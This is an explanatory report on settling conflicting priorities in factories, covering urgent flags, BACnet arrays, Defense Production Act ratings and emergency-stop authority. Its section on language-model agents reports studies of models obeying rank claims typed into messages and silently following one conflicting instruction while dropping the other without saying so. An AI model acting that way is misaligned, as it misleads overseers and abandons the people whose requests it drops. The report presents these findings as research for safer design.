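Marking A urgent gets it to its customer three hours sooner but delays B's customer by four. When B's manager marks B urgent too, the plan returns to what it was. Once all five jobs have a weight of 10, the weights make no difference, because multiplying every weight by the same number never changes which plan is best. This is priority inflation. The flags no longer show which jobs are urgent, but no manager can safely stop using them, since a job left at 1 would have lower priority than all the others. A manager with a real emergency now has to create a higher level, and the process starts again.

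*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a mathematical study of machines with several owners, describes the same incentive. Owners may misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them, and a satisfactory system would have to prevent this or cope with it.

The problem is familiar, but the evidence from workplaces is thin, and the two examples here are anecdotes. Archinect's *when everything is urgent nothing is urgent* describes a building contractor who sends the architect one urgent question, then two more, then five that all require an immediate response. In *Levels of priority as a concept* (2014), a blogger who works on software design recalls users gaming a "High Priority" setting that alerted a senior manager when a task overran.

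Factory staff have long expedited selected orders, pushing them through ahead of the plan. Miller and Fink, in *A study of expediting practices in manufacturing firms*, call expediting one of the most common and least optimised practices in production management. Their survey went to 1,768 manufacturing staff and received 182 usable replies, about 10%, so it may over-represent people with strong feelings about expediting.

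A plant could limit exaggerated claims of urgency by giving each manager a fixed number of urgent flags a week. It could also check afterwards whether the customer used the parts when the manager said they would. Checking is more work, but it penalises only false claims, whereas a quota also penalises a manager who has many truly urgent orders in one week.

### The 16 levels of BACnet

Building engineers deal with a similar conflict by ranking types of command, without asking anyone how urgent a case is. BACnet is a standard that lets heating, ventilation and lighting equipment from different makers communicate. The OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* lists a schedule program, a facility manager and a service technician as typical competitors for control of one piece of equipment. BACnet gives each commandable value, such as whether a fan is on or off, a priority array of 16 slots,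 where "priority" means the rank of a command, not the importance of a job.

Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* sets out the rule, which works like this for a fan:

1. A person or program writes "on" or "off" into the slot for its level. A command that arrives without a level goes into slot 16.
2. The fan follows the filled slot with the lowest number, because level 1 is the highest.
3. To withdraw a command, someone writes the value NULL into its slot, which empties it.
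4. If all 16 slots are empty, the fan follows a stored default called Relinquish_Default.

The standard reserves only some of the levels, as Chipkin's *What is a BACnet priority array?* shows.

| Level | Use |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 5 | Critical equipment control |
| 6 | Minimum on/off times |
| 8 | Manual operator |
| 3, 4, 7 and 9 to 16 | Available for other uses |

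Makers use the unassigned priority levels differently. The building automation software of Beckhoff, a German maker of industrial controls, puts manual override on site at level 7 and manual override from a distance at level 8, so a technician beside the fan outranks an operator elsewhere. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) uses level 7 for a delay for heavy equipment. Staff at a site with both makers' products have to agree on what level 7 means before anyone can rely on it.

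One weakness of the array is that a forgotten high-priority command keeps overriding lower-priority ones. In software from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, ordinary commands default to level 16, and values that an operator forces go to level 8. Suppose a technician forces a fan on for a test and goes home without releasing the command. That evening the schedule writes "off" at level 16 without an error, but the fan keeps running, and it will run every night until someone clears slot 8. If a smoke alarm writes "off" at level 2, the fan stops. When the alarm clears and releases its slot, the fan starts again because the technician's command is still there. A forgotten command at level 1 would be worse, since it would also block automatic life safety commands at level 2.

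When someone clears slot 8, the fan follows the schedule's most recent command, not whatever it was doing before the test. This is the best feature of the design, because nobody has to remember and restore an earlier state. People still have to notice the override, which one Siemens screen marks with an orange hand. According to Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*, users can release any level their privileges cover, so the technician's colleagues can clear the slot if they have access to level 8.

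That access also lets colleagues undo a command that the technician still needs. Each slot holds one value, so when two technicians write different values at level 8, the later command replaces the earlier one. Some values have no array, and Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that the last write to those always takes effect.

BACnet therefore settles conflicts between different types of command, such as safety against comfort. The two managers in the robot cell give the same type of command at the same level, so a priority array would keep whichever command arrived last. It also can't compare 3 hours of delay to one customer with 9 hours to another. A plant could sensibly use such an array to decide who controls a robot's motor, but it would need another way to decide which customer waits.

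### A machine that serves people with different beliefs

Two managers may also disagree because they expect different things to happen. For example, one thinks a supplier will deliver tonight and the other doesn't, so they disagree about which job the cell should prepare for. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) examines what a machine should do for several people, called principals, with different aims and beliefs.

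Critch and Russell look for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. Each person judges a policy by their own beliefs. If everyone has the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that the machine should maximise a fixed weighted sum of the people's utilities, which are numbers for how much each of them values an outcome. They prove that fixed weights are not enough when beliefs differ.

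In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake.

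No fixed weighting gives both Alice and Bob 27. If Alice's share of the weight is below a third, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Between a third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Above two thirds, Alice always gets the whole cake. At exactly a third or two thirds, the robot can mix the neighbouring options, but it still can't give both of them 27.

The general result is that, at each step, a Pareto-optimal machine chooses the action $a$ that maximises

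$$w_1 P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o, a] + w_2 P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o, a]$$

Here $o$ is everything the machine has observed so far, and $P_1(o)$ is the probability of those observations under the first person's beliefs, given the machine's earlier actions. $E_1[U_1 \mid o, a]$ is the utility the first person would now expect from action $a$, by their own beliefs, and $w_1$ is that person's starting weight. The other terms are the same quantities for the second person.

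If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so Alice now counts nine times as much and gets the cake. Smaller differences in forecasting also compound. Suppose one manager gave a 60% chance to each of ten independent events that then happened, and another gave each 50%. The ratio of their weights would become $1.2^{10}$, or about 6 to 1.

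Critch concedes that this is a little counterintuitive. It makes sense for a machine to rely more on the better forecaster's predictions, but this machine also does more of what the better forecaster wants. The argument for this is that the policy works like a bet between the two people. If there is another bet they would both accept, both could still do better in their own judgment, so the policy is not yet Pareto-optimal.

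Bob could reasonably object once the cake turns out to be red. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such an agreement helps only if people still uphold it after the bets are settled. In a plant, a manager who forecast badly would lose influence over the schedule, but his or her customers would need their parts as much as before.

A more basic problem is that the bet raises what both people expect to get but lowers the total they actually get. Splitting the cake produces 20 + 20 = 40, while the bet always produces 30 + 0 = 30. Both people expect to do better because each believes the other is wrong. A plant's owner pays for every late order, whichever manager was right about the supplier, and would normally want the 40. The theorem therefore fits two companies that share a machine and answer to nobody better than it fits two managers with the same employer.

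Critch and Russell assume that the people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. But in most plants, the managers could first share what the supplier told them, and the disagreement might then disappear. The theorem also does not set the starting weights. Critch notes that a policy that serves only one person is Pareto-optimal too, so somebody still has to decide how much each manager counts at the beginning.

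### Language-model agents that receive conflicting instructions

When managers' requests pass through a language model before reaching the scheduler, the conflict may be resolved before anyone assigns a weight to either request. If two managers each write that their job must go first, the model can output a single order of work that doesn't show they disagreed.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models as assistants to several people at once. They gave each simulated user a role and a level of authority from 1 to 10. In one case, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer asks for it to continue. The assistant has to list the requests it accepts and refuses, then carry out the accepted ones. When requests conflict, the one from the user with more authority takes priority, as long as it fits the company's overall aims.

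The best models chose well between conflicting priorities. On a 100-point score that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals, Gemini 3 Pro reached 97.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each reached 96.9. But GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 and its successor GPT-5.2 only 57.1, so a plant can't assume that a newer model will arbitrate better. Conflict also made models less accurate at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the users agreed to 86.8% when they did not.

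Language models resolve conflicting instructions less accurately when there are more ranks of priority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, built 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks, and labelled each instruction with a number that showed its rank. A model failed a task if it missed one instruction. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7%. In a separate comparison, the researchers raised the number of ranks from 6 to 12 while keeping the number of instructions to obey constant, and accuracy fell by between 6.8 and 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% to 60.9%. When instructions had equal rank, the researchers told the models to follow the later one.

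*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) describes experiments that resemble a conflict between two managers of the same rank. The researchers gave 14 openly available models 1,080 scenarios with incompatible instructions, such as which file to write to, and collected almost 1.9 million replies. They kept the wording fixed and changed only how the instructions arrived. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share was only 23% to 63%. Plant software that collects both managers' requests in one message could therefore unintentionally favour whoever is listed first, and forwarding the requests separately could reverse the result.

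Models also respond to claims of rank in the text. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six 2024 models on pairs of contradictory demands, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. They put the demand that should win in the system message, the part of the input that a service's operator controls. The models followed a single demand 75% to 91% of the time, but when two demands conflicted, they obeyed the higher-ranked one alone in 10% to 46% of replies on average. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a related test in which the text attributes a demand to either a chief executive or an intern. Laddha and colleagues report that phrases such as "CEO requires" influenced models more than the system message did.

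Some newer models give the system message more weight. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) covers 41 types of conflict and reports that using the system message raised compliance by 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B and by about 20 for two other models. Even so, a plant should take a manager's rank from the login and never from what a message says, since anyone can type that the chief executive wants something.

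The models rarely mention that they have chosen a side. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, assigned five small and medium-sized models two opposing roles of equal standing, such as buyer and seller. The conflict came up in 96% of the answers when the researchers asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but in only half when they set an ordinary task. In 45% of the task answers, the model followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of those leaned to one side. Laddha and colleagues found even less disclosure, with no model flagging or hedging the conflict in more than 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two instructions. Their search for fixed keywords may have missed some warnings.

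These experiments used roles, file names and writing styles, not production orders, and stronger models may disclose more. But the gap between the 96% and the half suggests that the models often recognise a conflict and carry on, so software could ask the model about conflicts in a separate step before it plans anything. The robot cell doesn't need that step, because ordinary code can calculate that six hours of work are due in three, stop the model from choosing, and send the tie to a named person. The message should include the 9-hour delay to job A, because neither manager has a reason to bring it up.

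## Can a government put its order first, and what does that displace?

A government can put its own order first at a company it does not own, ahead of customers who have no say. The two managers in the robot cell, by contrast, share an employer who can settle their argument. The most developed system for prioritizing government orders is the US Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs under the Defense Production Act of 1950. "Defense" has a broad meaning here. The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), lists the COVID-19 pandemic, clean energy and mineral production among recent reasons for invoking the Act. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 orders a year under the system, so such orders are routine for many American suppliers.

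These orders carry one of two priority ratings, which work as strict priority classes. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6*, DX orders come before all others, and DO orders come before unrated orders, which are a company's ordinary business. Orders with the same rating have equal priority.

### What a rated order requires

Under the rule that FEMA, the US emergency agency, reproduces in *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a company must accept every rated order and fill it regardless of the orders it has already accepted. The company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose different terms.

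But a rated order does not automatically go to the front of the queue. It must state a delivery date, and "immediately" or "as soon as possible" does not count. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Preferential scheduling* requires the company to change its schedule only if it cannot otherwise meet the dates on its rated orders. The company must then delay unrated work, even if that means diverting items that are half finished or ready to ship.

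In the robot cell, how much work a rated order displaces therefore depends on its due date. Suppose a rated order takes 3 hours and arrives just before job A starts. The table shows the smallest delay to the ordinary jobs that still lets the rated order finish on time.

| Rated order due at | Best place in the queue | A, B and C late by, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 3 | First | 9 h |
| Hour 7 | Second, after A | 6 h |
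| Hour 10 | Third, after B | 3 h |
| Hour 15 | Last | 0 h |

These figures would be the same for a DO or a DX rating, because the cell has no other rated work. A scheduler that put every rated order first would cause 9 hours of delay in all four cases, and all of that delay would be unnecessary in the last case.

When accepted orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. If both are due on the same day, the company gives precedence to the one it received first. This rule is easy to apply, but it can increase total lateness. Suppose that after a breakdown a plant has two DO orders left. One needs eight days of work and is due in five days, and the other needs one day and is due in six. The rule puts the eight-day order first, which makes both orders three days late. In the opposite sequence, the short order would be on time and the long one four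 days late. A scheduler that minimised total lateness would choose that sequence and break the rule.

The rating also passes down the supply chain. If the bracket plant receives an order rated DO-A3, where A3 identifies naval ships, it must put the same rating on its order for steel, and the steel supplier must do the same with its suppliers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) applies the same duty to orders for emergency preparedness. One rating can therefore delay other customers' orders at companies that have never dealt with the government.

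Companies may use a rating only to obtain what the rated order needs, and wilful violations are a crime. That makes a rating harder to inflate than a manager's urgent flag. It can still lose its effect at a plant that works mainly for the armed forces, where almost every job may be rated DO, much as raising all five weights to 10 left the robot cell's plan unchanged. The plant then sequences jobs by delivery date.

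### When a company must refuse, and whom it can ask

A company must refuse a delivery date it can't meet and offer the earliest date it can. Under both the Commerce Department's and FEMA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a conflict with unrated or lower-rated work is not a sufficient reason to refuse.

This would prevent the tie between the two managers' rush jobs if both were DO orders and one arrived first. Once the plant had promised hour 3 to the first customer, it would have to refuse it to the second and offer hour 6. If the second order were DX, the plant would have to give it hour 3 and tell the DO customer about the delay.

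In other cases, a company may choose to refuse an order, for example if the buyer won't meet the company's normal terms of sale or wants something it does not supply. Losing a valuable unrated contract is not a ground for refusal.

If a company cannot resolve a conflict between rated orders, it can request special priorities assistance from the Commerce Department or the agency behind the order. eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the government's online edition of the regulation, lists a form for this, BIS-999, and separate procedures for exceptions and appeals. A company can seek an exception if a rule causes it exceptional hardship, but it must normally keep complying while officials consider the request, so an exception may come too late for a displaced customer who needs parts this week.

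### The vaccine orders that displaced Tepezza

Tepezza treats thyroid eye disease, which can push the eyes forward and cause double vision. Patients receive eight infusions, three weeks apart. In 2020 Tepezza's maker, Horizon Therapeutics, relied on the contract manufacturer Catalent to fill vials with the drug. Catalent was also working on COVID-19 vaccines for the US government.

In December 2020, Horizon announced that Catalent had cancelled guaranteed production slots for Tepezza. The government had ordered Catalent to prioritise vaccines under the Defense Production Act. Tepezza was in short supply from late December until April 2021. Horizon reported that Tepezza sales fell from about $344 million in the last quarter of 2020 to $2.1 million in the first quarter of 2021, then rose to $453 million in the second.

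Horizon lost sales and patients lost access to the drug, including some who would have been partway through their eight infusions. The sales figures do not show how many people missed a dose or started late, or whether the delay harmed their sight. They also don't separate the effect of the cancelled slots from changes in demand, although a 99% collapse followed by a full recovery is hard to explain otherwise.

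In March 2021, the US drug regulator approved a larger production process for Horizon's drug that gave more vials from each slot. Horizon could then resume supplying the market, using fewer slots, without winning a legal dispute.

Catalent could not have refused the vaccine orders just because it had promised the slots to Horizon, but the government could have changed the decision. Under Commerce's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, either the department or whoever placed a rated order can change or cancel its rating. The US health department has equivalent powers under a parallel system for health resources. Officials could therefore have accepted later vaccine deliveries to free a slot for Tepezza.

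Putting vaccines first was easy to defend when the pandemic was killing thousands of Americans a day, but it is less clear that Tepezza had to lose so many slots. The public announcements did not give the vaccine delivery dates, so outsiders cannot check whether a different sequence would have met those dates with less disruption. The rules also did not require anyone to compare the medical harm from delaying each product. Because Tepezza was unrated, it ranked with everything else Catalent made for ordinary customers.

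### The Act's expiry date and a new kind of order

Most of the Defense Production Act, the main legal basis for US ratings, is due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Congress postponed the expiry from 30 September with the text in the Congressional Record (2026). That extension was part of a stopgap funding act that became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act by five years and amend it.

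A lapse is a realistic possibility. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and another in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) identifies four provisions that never expire, and the power to impose priorities is not among them. The rating system also rests partly on older military procurement laws, which could keep some defence ratings in force. A plant with a rated order in its queue on 12 December might need legal advice on whether the rating still applies.

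Besides moving one order ahead of another, the government can allocate materials by directing who receives them. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an allocation order for tungsten scrap and "black mass", the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries. US sellers must allocate all their monthly sales of these materials to US buyers unless the bureau grants an exception (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The order runs from 27 August 2026 to 27 August 2027 unless the bureau adjusts it, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026). It displaces foreign buyers, whose contracts may predate it.

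An allocation order is easier to turn into software than an urgent flag because, according to the eCFR, it must state its start and end dates and how it relates to DX, DO and unrated orders. A scheduler could automatically apply the restriction on the first day and remove it after the last.

### The European request that a company can decline

The European Union has a weaker power under its *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), which has applied since 29 May 2026. The European Commission can make a "priority-rated request", which asks a company to put the production or supply of certain goods first.

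Several things have to happen before the Commission can make one. Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *歐盟「內部市場市場緊急與韌性法IMERA」簡介* (2024), describes the sequence:

1. The Council, which represents the member states, activates an emergency mode for up to six months. It can extend this by up to six months at a time.
2. The Council adopts a list of goods and services that matter in the crisis.
3. The Commission finds a serious and persistent shortage of a listed good that the Act's other measures cannot resolve.
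4. The Commission consults the company's home country and takes its view into account before sending the request.

A European company may accept or decline the request. If it explicitly accepts and then fails to comply, deliberately or through gross negligence, the Commission can take action against it. An American company, by contrast, has a duty to comply and only limited grounds for refusing. The European request goes to named companies and carries no rating that passes automatically to their suppliers.

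Under the European rules, a manufacturer in Catalent's position could have considered its existing customers before answering, and perhaps offered the Commission only some of its slots. That protects people who depend on an unlisted product, but it also means a government cannot count on capacity in a crisis, because the owner may decline to provide it. The Commission can make refusals less likely by first finding out who has spare capacity. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *EU internal market emergency measures*, it can ask companies about their capacity, stocks and expected output.

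### What a scheduler would need

Both sets of rules impose duties on companies, whatever software they use, and neither describes how a scheduler should carry out those duties. The requirements below are inferences from the rules, except where they restate a legal duty.

A scheduler first needs proof that the rating is genuine. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires a rated order to contain the rating, a delivery date, an authorised person's signature and a certifying statement that begins "This is a rated order certified for national defense use". Software can check that all four are present, but anyone can copy the statement, so the plant should confirm the signature with the buyer through a known contact. A language model that reads "DX" in an email should not be able to set the rating. The scheduler should also record when the order arrived, because that can decide a tie.

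The order of precedence should come from the rules, not from weights. The scheduler could place DX orders first in its calculation, then DO orders, using delivery dates and then receipt dates to settle conflicts within each class. It could then arrange the unrated jobs to minimize their weighted lateness while keeping every rated order on time. An order placed first in the calculation can still run later on the machine. In the robot cell, for example, the order due at hour 15 would still run last.

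US companies must keep records of their rated transactions for at least three years. A useful record would also list each displaced unrated job, its old and new times, and the rated order that displaced it. Staff could then warn the affected customers, who would have evidence for asking officials to change a date. If the government cancelled the rating, the scheduler should calculate a new plan from current conditions, since the old plan might assign work to a machine that has since broken down.

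Finally, a named person should handle refusals. The scheduler can calculate the earliest possible delivery date, which the company must offer when it refuses the requested one, but it is less suited to deciding whether a buyer has rejected the company's normal terms or whether a hardship is exceptional. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) allows an emergency order to include a deadline for accepting or rejecting it. That deadline may be only hours away, so the person handling refusals also needs a deputy.

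If nobody answers a valid US order, the scheduler could reserve capacity provisionally, since the company will probably have to accept. It should leave the schedule unchanged if a European request goes unanswered, because the duty begins only when the company explicitly accepts.

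## Who is allowed to override the system?

A DX rating can put an order ahead of every other customer's, but it gives nobody the right to keep a press running. If the scheduler in the bracket plant has just moved a DX order onto a press and a worker notices a colleague's sleeve close to the die, the worker presses the emergency stop and the order waits. The worker and the official who placed the order have authority at different layers of the plant, so the worker can't decide which customer comes first and the official can't decide whether the ram may move.

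People can also delegate control of the work and keep an override. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six groups, two of which concern authority. One covers how people and robots divide control while they work, for example when a supervisor authorises a restart. The other covers what designers fix beforehand, including the overrides that people keep however they divide the work. A production manager who leaves the scheduler in charge overnight can delegate the plan for those hours, but not control of the night workers' stop buttons.

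### Six override holders in one plant

Suppose the bracket plant has stamping presses, the robot cell, a dozen mobile robots and its own small substation. At night, an operator in another town watches the mobile robots. The robots' maker has a service link to them. The plant buys cheaper electricity under a contract that lets the grid operator reduce the plant's supply during a shortage.

| Override holder | What they can do | Layer they reach | What they can't do |
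|---|---|---|---|
| Worker at the machine | Press an emergency stop, or take manual control if trained | Safety layer and controllers | Change the order of jobs |
| Remote operator | Stop or restart a mobile robot, or send it to a safe place | Fleet manager and the robots' controllers | Release an emergency stop on the floor |
| Production manager | Put a displaced job back, or freeze the plan | Scheduler | Restart a press that someone has stopped for safety |
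| Safety engineer | Take a machine out of service, or change its limits after a new risk assessment | Safety layer | Choose which customer waits |
| Equipment maker | Change or disable software through the service link | Controllers and fleet manager | See who is standing beside the robot |
| Grid operator | Order a cut in power use, or disconnect the plant | The electricity supply beneath every layer | Pick which press keeps running |

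The rows are not a ranking. An override from outside the plant often affects many machines but gives little control over which ones stop. If the grid operator orders the plant to halve its consumption within fifteen minutes, somebody in the plant still has to decide which presses stay on. The production manager would probably keep the press with the DX order running and let the scheduler rearrange the rest. If nobody at the plant responds, the grid operator may open the breaker, which stops the DX order along with everything else.

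The people who can override the system also act at different speeds. A worker can stop a press in less than a second. A safety engineer may need days to reassess a speed limit, but the new limit then applies to every later shift. The production manager's override falls in between. It changes what happens next, so it can't help someone already caught in a machine.

### The emergency stop outranks everything else

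ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, gives the stop precedence over all other functions in every operating mode. An emergency stop therefore halts a press whether it is running a DX order or a technician is moving it by hand. But the stop must not disable other protection, such as a device for freeing a trapped person.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets the same precedence and also requires an emergency stop command to last until someone deliberately releases the device. Releasing it must only permit a restart, not trigger one. Ordinary stop controls must also take priority over start controls. Designers may leave out the emergency stop where it would not reduce the risk, and must never use it as a substitute for guards or other safeguards.

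These rules make it easy to stop a machine and hard to restart it, because somebody can lose a hand in a needless start, while a needless stop only loses the plant some minutes of output. A scheduler should therefore treat a press in emergency stop as unavailable for an unknown time. It can move the press's jobs elsewhere, but it should have no command for releasing the stop, however late the DX order is.

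After other stoppages, the regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard. A robot that paused because a conveyor was full can therefore resume by itself. A worker who wants to reach in and clear a jam should not rely on such a pause, and should isolate the machine from its energy supply. The regulation requires lockable isolators where reconnection could endanger somebody. A technician who holds the only key can keep the machine off even if the plant manager wants it restarted.

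Workers also need to know what each emergency stop button stops. ISO 13850 calls this the button's span of control and requires designers to define it. If the button beside a press stops only the press, a robot arm that feeds it might keep pushing metal towards the die. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires the stop controls on linked machines to stop related equipment too, if its continued operation may be dangerous. Mobile robots complicate this because the equipment near a button keeps changing, so a worker may press the nearest button without stopping a robot that is driving past.

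### One point of control at a time

A robot should accept commands to move from only one place, although people can stop it from many. Where a machine has several control positions, the Machinery Regulation requires that using one disables the others, except for stops and emergency stops. Otherwise, a colleague at another panel, seeing only an idle robot, could start the next job while a technician is adjusting the robot's gripper.

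When a technician takes local control of a robot with a teach pendant, a handheld panel for moving and programming it, no other source may start a motion or take control back. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots revised in 2025, calls this a single point of control. The rule applies to software as much as to people, so even if the scheduler has assigned the robot a job at ten o'clock, the robot must stay where the technician put it.

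Electrical substations use a version with more levels. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, covers commands from the circuit breaker itself, the panel for that section of the substation, the station's control room and a distant control centre. Local/remote switches determine which level has control. Each command carries a code for its origin, and the equipment rejects any command from a level that the switches exclude, reporting that the switching hierarchy blocked it. Several levels can operate at once only if engineers choose that setting.

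When a maintenance crew switches a breaker to local, a control centre 100 km away cannot close it. The crew still isolates and earths the line, because the switch alone is not enough to keep them safe. Protection relays, which open a breaker when they detect a fault, normally have their own connection to it, so they can still open it when it is set to local.

A substation refuses a lower-ranking command outright, whereas the BACnet priority array holds it until somebody clears the slot above it. With refusal, the remote operator finds out immediately, and no forgotten command takes effect after the crew leaves. This seems the safer design for a robot that people work beside.

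### Why the person at the machine usually comes first

The person at the machine is the one it can injure. They can also hear a bearing fail, smell smoke and see around a pillar that blocks the camera, while a remote operator has to act on a delayed view of part of the scene. A hard-wired button at the machine still works when the network fails.

Under the Machinery Regulation, an operator must be able to check from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning that leaves people time to get out or prevent the start. Someone standing beside a small press can check by looking, but a remote operator needs cameras that cover the whole danger zone or sensors that detect people in it.

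A worker beside a machine may be right about a nearby danger but unable to see how stopping the machine affects the rest of the site. Stopping a leaking pump may cut the cooling to a furnace in the next hall. Halting a mobile robot to pick up a dropped glove may leave the robot across a fire exit, a problem that a remote operator with a map of the fleet would see first.

The rule also fails when the person at the machine leaves. A technician may switch a robot to local control, finish the repair and go home without switching it back. The single point of control then locks out the remote operator, and at night there may be nobody on site to reset the switch. The rule can't apply in a lights-off plant when no one is on the floor. It can also fail when a worker is injured, since someone who is trapped may be unable to reach any control.

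Sometimes the person at the machine shouldn't be there or doesn't know how to operate it. A visitor or a new cleaner should still be able to press the emergency stop button, because almost any adult can recognise a person in danger, but neither should be able to drive the robot. Being present is a good reason to let someone stop a machine, but a weak reason to let them command it and no reason to let them reorder the queue.

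### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, machine makers work under the 2006 directive it replaces, which already contains similar rules on stops and control positions. The new regulation adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement.

Where relevant, such a machine must have what the European Union calls a supervisory function, which lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts. The supervisor can order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, but the machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive. The machine must also perform its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, so a remote start cannot make a robot drive into a person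 its sensors have detected.

Under these limits, if a robot in the bracket plant stops in front of a fallen carton, the supervisor may restart it or send it to a safe place, but may not use the supervisory function to steer it around the carton. Someone who guides a machine by remote control counts as a driver, and the maker has to design for remote driving separately. The restriction reduces the damage that a tired supervisor or someone with a stolen password can do, but some sites will need a person nearby to move cartons.

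The regulation permits the supervisor's actions, including stopping the machine, only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this would take away the remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor might most want it. Another part of the regulation requires that nothing impede the stopping of moving parts, so a sensible designer would restrict only starting and moving the machine and leave the stop available.

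The regulation also limits machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct them to keep them safe. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings if doing so could create a hazard. A production manager therefore cannot lawfully save time by having the learning software raise a robot's speed beyond what the safety assessment allows.

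Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the people who oversee them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify whether the overseer should be the worker, the manager or somebody else.

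Most of these requirements do not apply yet, and makers of machinery may never deal with Article 14 directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026. KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards, gives the new dates in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as certain AI systems in employment, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

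According to law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the Act's product list to end a double set of obligations. Requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will instead appear in the Machinery Regulation itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* obliges the European Commission to add them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers in an existing law. KAN describes this amendment as contentious. How far a machine's AI will need an override like the one in Article 14 depends on what the Commission writes.

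A scheduler will often fall outside both sets of high-risk rules. The Omnibus narrows the term "safety component", which helps decide whether an AI system counts as high-risk. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as automation or "performance optimisation". The provider's stated purpose determines whether a system is excluded. This test is less convincing for a scheduler that sends ten robots through a narrow aisle at shift change than for software that only changes the order in which brackets are processed, because a plan can raise the risk to people even if the provider intended only to save time.

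Scheduling software can still be high-risk under the AI Act if it allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. A scheduler that only moves a job to press 3 probably isn't covered, but one that also gives the job to whichever worker has been fastest this week probably is. From December 2027, someone would need to be able to override that choice of worker. The planner's right to reverse the choice of press comes from the plant's own rules and the software's settings.

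### The master of an autonomous ship

Shipping has specified who is in command more explicitly than manufacturing has. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for ships that can operate with varying degrees of independence from people. The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), requires every such ship, whatever its mode of operation, to have a human master who has the means to intervene.

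The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre, a place ashore or elsewhere from which people operate some or all of the ship's functions. If anybody is on board, though, the master should be too. The reason given in the code is the safety of people and operations. The same preference for the person on the spot applies to a robot cell, for a similar reason.

Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. Control must not come from two locations at once, and displays on the ship and in the remote centre must show which location has it. Before taking over, a new master needs enough time and information to understand the situation. Factories could easily copy these rules. A screen that names the person in control of the mobile robots costs little, and someone who takes over at ten in the evening should get time and information as well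 as a password.

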